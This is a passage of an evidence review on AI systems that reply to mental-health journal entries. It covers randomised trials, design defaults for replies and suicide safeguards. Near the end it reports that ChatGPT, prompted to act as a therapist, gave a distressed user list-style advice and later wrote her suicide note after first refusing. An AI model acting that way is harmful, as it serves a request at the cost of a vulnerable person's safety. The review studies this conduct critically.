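Two larger trials published in January 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of the AI's replies, because the groups in each trial worked through the same material. Both trials used cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) instead of expressive writing. CBT teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts, and written exercises are a large part of it.

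In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,187 Japanese adults to an online course with AI feedback, the same course without it, or a waiting list. Each week for six weeks, people in the two courses watched a 15-minute video and filled in a seven-column record of a situation, their thoughts about it and their feelings. In the course with AI feedback, an animated character sympathised with what they had written and suggested improvements. In the course without it, the character kept a neutral face and gave only neutral responses such as "Uh-huh".

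The neutral character is a clever control. Both groups knew they were using "the latest technology", but neither knew which version it had. Everyone got a response, so the groups differed only in whether the response related to what they had written.

People who received the real feedback were more likely to keep doing the exercises, with 23% higher odds of taking part each week. But their average depression scores were no better than the other groups' after seven weeks or three months later. The course without AI didn't beat the waiting list either, although it had shown an effect size of 0.65 in an earlier, much smaller trial. If the exercises weren't working, good feedback on them may have made little difference.

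So and colleagues emphasize two further results. First, people who got sympathetic feedback in the first week had about ten times the odds of doing an exercise in every later week, while practical advice made no clear difference. But people had to write something to get sympathy, and those who do the first week's exercise are more likely to do the second anyway. Second, among people who completed at least three sessions, only those with AI feedback were less likely than the waiting list to have a high depression score at follow-up. That result barely reached significance (p = .046), and it compares people who stayed with a course to a waiting list that had no course to drop out of.

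The AI was also an older kind of language software, trained on 28,718 records from earlier users, and today's models can respond to an entry much more precisely. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues tested a newer system in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (2026). They gave 322 Americans with symptoms of anxiety or depression an app called Limbic Care, in which an AI talked them through CBT exercises. Another 218 got a digital workbook with the same exercises and blank boxes to write in.

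Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it. Anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups. Limbic, which makes the app, employs several of the researchers, so any bias in the trial would probably favour the AI.

This is the best evidence so far that getting people to spend longer with a program doesn't necessarily help them more. Perhaps most of the benefit came in the first hour, or perhaps people spent much of the extra time on pleasant conversation. Those who chose the app's guided therapy sessions did improve more in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated from the start.

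The table applies the detection formula to the randomised comparisons, before any adjustment for starting scores or for people who dropped out.

| Trial | What people without AI replies did | Smallest effect it could reliably detect (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vowels and colleagues | Guided writing about a conflict | 0.35 |
| Li | One sentence a day | 0.40 |
| Cancer survivors' trial | Usual care | 0.63 |
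| So and colleagues | The same exercises with neutral replies | 0.20 |
| McFadyen and colleagues | The same exercises in a workbook | 0.25 |

Even the largest of these trials could have missed a benefit of 0.15, but the results make it unlikely that the replies tested had large effects on depression or anxiety beyond those of the same exercises alone.

### The missing trial

A trial of answering journals should start with standard expressive writing. Everyone would write about a difficult experience for 20 minutes on each of four days, with the usual instructions to explore their deepest thoughts and feelings. Replies would come only after the writing, so that they couldn't interrupt it. Chance would decide what happened in the next five minutes:

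| Group | Last five minutes of each session |
| --- | --- |
| No reply | Reread the entry and add anything that comes to mind |
| Question | Read one open question about the entry and answer it |
| Comfort | Read a sympathetic reply and add anything that comes to mind |
| Reframing | Read a different interpretation of the event and respond to it |

The first group needs those five minutes as well. Otherwise, anyone who got a reply would also have spent longer on the experience, and the trial would repeat the timing problem in Heffner's study. The same AI model should write all three kinds of reply, at about the same length. Raters who don't know which group each reply belongs to should check that the comforting replies contain no new interpretation and that the questions are open.

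The researchers would have to decide what to tell people beforehand. They could tell everyone that an AI would read the entry and might respond. Any difference between the groups would then come from the reply itself, so this design is better for finding out why replies help or harm. But the group without replies would no longer be writing privately, and if people are more guarded when they expect a reader, all four groups would be guarded. The researchers could instead tell each group the truth about its own condition. The comparison would then include any loss of frankness, which makes this design more useful to someone choosing between a notebook and a journal that answers.

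Mood ratings straight after each session would be worth collecting, mainly to see whether they predict anything. The main outcome should be measured later, for example as distress about the event three months afterwards, with another check at six months. The researchers should choose this outcome in advance and analyze everyone they assigned to a group. Dropouts are a serious problem even in short studies. In the gratitude experiment by Bui and colleagues, 612 people began a single session and 401 were analyzed.

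The trial would have to be big. Comparing each kind of reply with no reply takes three tests, so the significance cut-off must be stricter, which raises the 15.7 in the formula to about 20.9. Detecting a difference of 0.15 would then take about 930 people per group, or about 600 after adjusting for starting scores, assuming a correlation of 0.6. If a third dropped out, as in the breakup trial, the researchers would need to recruit about 900 per group, or 3,600 in all. A fifth group doing neutral writing would add 900 people but show whether the expressive writing had worked at all, which was the problem in the Japanese trial.

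That is far more people than a university laboratory usually recruits, but not many for a popular app. Milham and colleagues checked some of their findings against data from 16,630 people in the general population. A company that makes an answering journal could randomly turn off replies for some consenting users and follow them for six months. The results would apply best to people who had already chosen such a journal, the same group whose entries an AI is answering now.

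## How an AI should reply to a journal entry

Developers of AI journals can't put off deciding whether to reply until that trial is done, because their software either replies or stays silent each time someone finishes an entry. A paper diary can't reply, but an AI can, so its silence is a decision that somebody made. That decision matters most when an entry mentions suicide.

For ordinary entries, the most defensible approach is for the AI to reply only when the writer has finished and wants a reply. It should write two or three sentences, mention something specific from the entry and ask at most one question. It should stop after one or two exchanges. Much of this advice comes from theory or from studies of something other than a journal.

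| Choice | Sensible default | Main support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to reply | Let the writer choose each time | Experiments on who keeps using a program; only theory on who benefits |
| When to reply | After the writer has finished | One experiment with human therapists, with conflicting analyses |
| What comes first | Specific acknowledgement, then a question | Experiments with human listeners on new interpretations; theory for the order |
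| How long | Two or three sentences | Theory and one family's account |
| Earlier entries | Bring them up only with permission | Interviews and one study without random assignment |
| Wording | Only on request | Interviews and an experiment on gratitude writing |
| When to end | After one or two exchanges | Theory |

### What existing systems do

*Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 papers on AI tools that help people track and reflect on their emotions. Thirteen of the papers describe journaling systems, five of which help people write. Augmentiary, for example, interprets entries and links them to older ones, while FutureLetter offers a sentence or a question when the writer gets stuck. Three others turn entries into pictures, such as cartoon monsters. Another three use data from people's phones or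 personal logs so they have less to write. One of these, AutoJournaling, infers people's feelings from a continuous stream of screenshots. The last two organise records of daily life into networks of linked memories.

Developers can build these systems, but there is still little evidence about what helps. Researchers tested 11 of the 13 on 25 people or fewer, and only two of the studies compared separate groups. Twelve studies recruited people from the general population instead of people with mental health problems. Liu and colleagues also note that most participants across the 45 papers were young and came from universities.

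Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) designed an older system, MindfulDiary, for psychiatric patients, working with Korean clinicians who had already tried paper diaries. One clinician recalled patients writing things like "I just felt bad today" and leaving out a big argument with another patient. MindfulDiary therefore replaced the blank page with a conversation. The AI model, GPT-4, began with small talk about the day, then asked about events and feelings, and was supposed to finish with a closing stage. After three exchanges, it showed the patient an editable summary written like a diary entry.

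In a four-week study by Kim and colleagues, 28 patients with major depression, aged 12 to 28, each wrote roughly 18 journal entries in an app. That is a good rate for people whose illness often makes writing hard, though the researchers sent a reminder to anyone who missed three days. Eight other patients started but didn't use the app enough to stay in the study. The researchers had no comparison group and did not report whether depression improved, so the study mostly shows that patients were willing to use the app.

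### Whether to reply, and when

The best argument for replying to every entry is that it keeps people writing. One MindfulDiary patient said an ordinary diary might have become tedious, but talking to an AI was fun. The larger trials of AI feedback also suggest this, but they found no clear gain in health, so there is no strong reason to impose a reply on someone who doesn't want one. A button marked "reply" under each finished entry would let people decide.

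Waiting to reply until the writer has finished protects any effect the writing has by itself. In the trial with 163 students, live messages from a therapist may have made writing less effective. In *MEM-STRESS*, a field study of a stress chatbot, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had people write about a stressful situation first and chat about it afterwards.

MindfulDiary did the opposite. Half of its patients' messages were 20 syllables or shorter, and a session lasted about seven minutes. That is probably an improvement for patients who would otherwise have written one line. But someone who could have written for 20 minutes may give a series of short answers instead of one long account if the AI responds after the first sentence.

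A journal could suit both kinds of people by staying silent until the writer presses "done", unless they ask for a question sooner. FutureLetter tries to detect when the writer is stuck, which is less reliable because a pause may mean the writer is thinking.

### What comes first, and how much of it

People usually want sympathy before a new interpretation, even if the interpretation helps more. Starting with an acknowledgement is therefore a reasonable compromise, though nobody has tested this order in replies to journal entries. MindfulDiary used a similar order, based on textbooks on psychiatric interviewing, and 72% of its AI's messages were questions.

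However, an AI's question can suggest its own answer. One 19-year-old patient wrote that she disliked studying but was working hard because of the college she hoped to attend. The AI suggested that studying could be "an investment for the future", and she agreed in almost the same words. It then asked whether she could bring the pride she felt in her video game character to her studies, and she said she would. Kim and colleagues present this as the AI offering a new perspective, which may have been useful. But she may also have been going along with a friendly suggestion, and we can't tell from the conversation.

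One psychiatrist in the study thought an AI could challenge patients more safely than a therapist. If a therapist asks whether a patient's mother was kind to her as a child, the patient may feel that the therapist is on the mother's side. The psychiatrist expected patients to react this way less often to an AI. That's plausible, but people can react badly to an AI too, as the student with visa problems did when he called his rewritten entry "empty talk."

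Nobody seems to have tested reply length on its own. Liu and colleagues argue for short replies because acute distress makes it harder to concentrate on long ones. A longer reply can show that the AI has understood more of the entry, but only if the extra sentences discuss the entry rather than give general advice.

Instructions alone may not keep replies short. Shimgekar and colleagues told their chatbots to recommend exactly one coping technique when giving advice, but the chatbots named almost two per session, though the automatic count may include ordinary uses of words like "grounding". A word limit enforced by the software would be more dependable.

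A two-sentence reply would be enough for the woman who missed the promotion: "You found out from the same email as everyone else, and you haven't told anyone at home. Is there someone there you'd like to tell?" The first sentence uses only facts from her entry. The second asks for a decision she can make that evening, and she can ignore the question if she just wanted to write.

### Remembering earlier entries

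An AI that remembers earlier entries can notice patterns and spare the writer from explaining everything again. But it can also keep returning to an early interpretation that the writer has dropped. Developers can have it start afresh each time, use all earlier entries, or ask before bringing them up.

The stress chatbot study compared two kinds of chatbot memory with 60 adults from a university community, who chatted every other day for four weeks. Both versions received summaries of earlier conversations, and one also received sleep, heart rate and activity data from a smart ring. Software compared each day's readings with the person's own average, and an AI model then wrote a cautious description of what the changes might mean.

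| Result | Ring data and conversations | Conversations only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average stress score, start → end (0–40) | 23.9 → 20.5 | 22.4 → 21.6 |
| Praised how well replies fitted them | 44.4% | 14.3% |
| Complained that the chatbot forgot earlier chats | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| Found suggestions generic or repetitive | 63.0% | 57.1% |

People noticed and liked the personal details, but they did not find the advice any less generic. In a model that used all the readings, stress fell by about 2.3 points more in the group with smart rings, with a margin of error from 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less. The researchers also didn't assign people to groups at random. Participants had answered different flyers, one of which offered the chance to try a ring, and the group with rings was slightly more stressed at the start, so its stress had more room to fall.

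That group also wrote less. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's memory may have replaced some of people's own reflection. In a journal, this would be a serious drawback, because someone who is told that she slept badly and must be tense has less reason to work out for herself what is wrong.

The chatbots had a memory but didn't always use it well. The version without ring data mentioned an event from an earlier session in only 0.5% of sessions, and when one person asked what they had discussed about their father, it answered vaguely. Of the people with rings, 48.1% reported problems with the sensor or the tracking. One complained of being told they had slept badly when they had slept well. An AI that misremembers a divorce or a death would make the same kind of mistake about something far more painful.

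Even accurate memories could harm some people. A psychiatrist in the MindfulDiary study worried that patients with delusions would reread old entries and conclude, "Yes, I'm right", especially if the AI's summaries emphasised the distorted parts. The researchers did not observe this, but they had excluded people with a history of psychosis.

Shimgekar and colleagues recommend presenting remembered data as a question and letting the person's account override it. Their chatbot linked one participant's rise in activity to stress, but the participant explained that it came from travelling with a partner. A journal could do this by asking permission, quoting the earlier entry with its date instead of paraphrasing it, and asking whether it still seems true.

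### Offering wording

MindfulDiary's summaries show why people might want an AI to write for them. One patient who had trouble putting sentences together liked telling the AI about the day and getting back a well-organised entry. Someone too depressed to write might otherwise have no entry at all.

But an AI's wording can make a text feel less like the writer's own, and it can leave out something important. The psychiatrists who used MindfulDiary found the summaries helpful, but the summaries left out the patients' tone and pace, which the psychiatrists use to judge how someone is doing. When a patient's mood or scores changed sharply, they went back to the original conversation. A journal should therefore suggest wording only when the writer asks, and should keep the writer's own version beside the new one.

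### When to end the exchange

Nobody has randomly assigned people to either a journal that ends the conversation or one that continues for as long as they like. The main reason to end it is the risk of rumination. If every reply ends with a question, the writer always has something more to answer, so the last reply shouldn't contain one.

MindfulDiary had a closing stage and a button for ending the session. Only 62 of the 4,410 messages belonged to the closing stage, so most sessions must have ended without reaching it. The breakup app set a fixed limit on turns. Roth reports in *ChatGPT will 'better detect' mental distress* that OpenAI added reminders to take a break to ChatGPT shortly before it launched GPT-5.

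A reminder leaves people free to continue, but someone caught up in a problem may be the least likely to follow it. A fixed limit could cut someone off at a bad moment. A journal could close by default after one or two exchanges and let the writer reopen the conversation, which would at least make continuing a deliberate choice. The limit should never apply to someone who may be in danger.

### What AI companies say they want

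Many journaling tools run on models from a few large companies, so these companies' aims affect how the tools reply. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In October 2025, the company added guidance on people's real-world relationships. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, who said this meant avoiding patterns that encourage "isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant".

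OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This resembles the argument for asking questions instead of supplying explanations. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how models should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want.

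Two changes to OpenAI's Model Spec could conflict when an AI replies to a journal entry. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules, so that style depends more on users' preferences, and added a principle about supporting users' own understanding and decisions. But most people who are upset prefer comfort, which may do little for their understanding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in practice and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. One such case is a sad journal entry from someone who may or may not want advice.

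*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes Anthropic's aims for its models, says the company wants Claude to be "honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". It warns against rigid rules for emotional conversations. It suggests that if Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help every time, even when this isn't in the person's interest, Claude might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs.

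These documents describe intentions, and OpenAI admits in the Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The company has published some test results, and *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that an October 2025 update reduced replies that broke the company's guidelines by about 65% to 80% across mental health topics. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

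That is a big relative improvement, but if 10 in every 100 replies had broken the guidelines before, two to four still would. OpenAI also wrote the guidelines, and tests of individual replies can miss reliance that builds up over weeks. The 28-day ChatGPT study is closer to the kind of test an AI journal needs. Personal conversations in that study seemed to make people less willing to confide in a human, which is the opposite of what OpenAI says it wants.

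### When an entry mentions suicide

Entries about suicide are the only kind that should always get a reply, whatever the writer has chosen for other entries. Someone who writes about suicide in a notebook knows that no answer will come, but in a journal that usually replies, silence could feel like indifference, and a question about something else could feel worse.

To guard against this risk, Kim and colleagues had patients fill in a questionnaire before every session. If patients reported a recent suicide attempt or serious thoughts of self-harm, the app offered calming material instead of the diary and alerted psychiatrists. If the subject came up during a conversation, the AI acknowledged the distress, gently asked how serious the thoughts were, and urged anyone with a specific plan to contact a hospital or helpline at once. Psychiatrists also got an alert and could join the conversation.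 The researchers watched every conversation live during each patient's first week and reviewed later ones within 12 hours. They paused one patient's use for three days until a clinician had reassessed the patient.

Few journaling apps could afford this much supervision. Patients who answered the screening honestly also lost access to the diary for the day, when they may have most wanted to write, so some people might learn to give safer answers.

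The stress chatbot had simpler instructions. If someone mentioned self-harm or suicide, it was to stop its usual coaching and encourage them to contact emergency services, a crisis line or someone they trusted. This advice is sensible, but one family's experience shows how it can fall short.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked in health policy, died by suicide in February 2025. According to *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR report published by MPR News, she had hidden how bad things were from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. She had confided in ChatGPT instead, using a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry. Months after her death, her best friend found the nearly 1,800-page conversation.

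When she mentioned suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT told her she was brave and gave her a six-step plan. It included seeing a therapist, writing down people to contact, and calling 988, the US crisis line. This is standard advice, but she already had a therapist and needed help telling that therapist the truth.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log, said that the chatbot responded to what Rottenberg asked for and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking what they had been like that day and what had happened just before they began. She would also have asked why Rottenberg didn't want to tell anyone. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, thinks the long lists of bullet points made the advice easy to ignore. The chatbot at first refused to write the note that Rottenberg left for her parents, but later wrote it, and Reiley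 said it didn't sound like her daughter.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have let more of her distress show to other people and might still be alive. Nobody can know whether she is right. Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of struggling and might have kept a paper diary just as secret. Her case shows that an AI can keep recommending help while nobody who could provide that help learns that anything is wrong, but a single case can't show whether chatbots make people more or less likely to seek help.

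A better reply would be short and direct. It would take the thoughts seriously, ask whether the writer is safe right now, give a crisis number for her country, and ask who could be with her. If she can't face telling anyone, the AI could help her write the first message. AI wording is easier to justify here than anywhere else in a journal because the message is meant to reach another person. These suggestions are based on what clinicians say they would do, and no published trial has tested them in replies to journal entries.

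### How far to press people towards human help

Since May 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to name a trusted contact who agrees to the role. If a conversation suggests a risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and offers ways to start talking to them. Trained staff then review the case. If they are seriously concerned, they send the contact a brief message that leaves out what the user wrote.

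Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, calls this a small step in the right direction. People can avoid it by using another account, and a contact who declines the invitation could add to the user's distress. Wilcox would prefer a trained person to be able to join the conversation.

The argument for pressing harder is that people at risk often hide it, and a journal may be the only place it shows. Whiteside, who struggled with suicidal thoughts as a young adult, says that telling "a real human" how she feels is an act of recovery. Even for less serious troubles, the benefits of writing may partly depend on talking to someone afterwards.

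The case against alerting others to a worrying entry is that people write frankly because they think nobody will act on it. If writing that they are tired of everything can trigger a message to their mother, some people will stop writing such things, and the journal will no longer show who is at risk. Constant referrals can also feel like a refusal to listen. However, some people want their entries to be read. One MindfulDiary patient asked their psychiatrist, "Have you seen what I wrote?"

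False alarms make automatic alerts especially difficult. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At the same rate, a journal with 100,000 users would have 150 such users a week. Software that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce 135 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The rate may well be higher among people who use a journal for their troubles, which would make a larger share of alerts correct, but many alerts would still be wrong. So a trained person should check an alert before anyone contacts a relative.

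It makes sense for an AI to encourage human contact more strongly as the danger grows. If an entry is about a missed promotion, the AI can simply ask whether the writer has someone to tell, without giving a helpline number. If someone has written for weeks about feeling alone and never mentioned another person, the AI could point this out and ask why. When someone writes about suicide, it should encourage human contact clearly and more than once, even at the risk of annoying them. Before people write their first entry, they should know how the AI will respond, who might read what they write, and what would make the company contact someone else.
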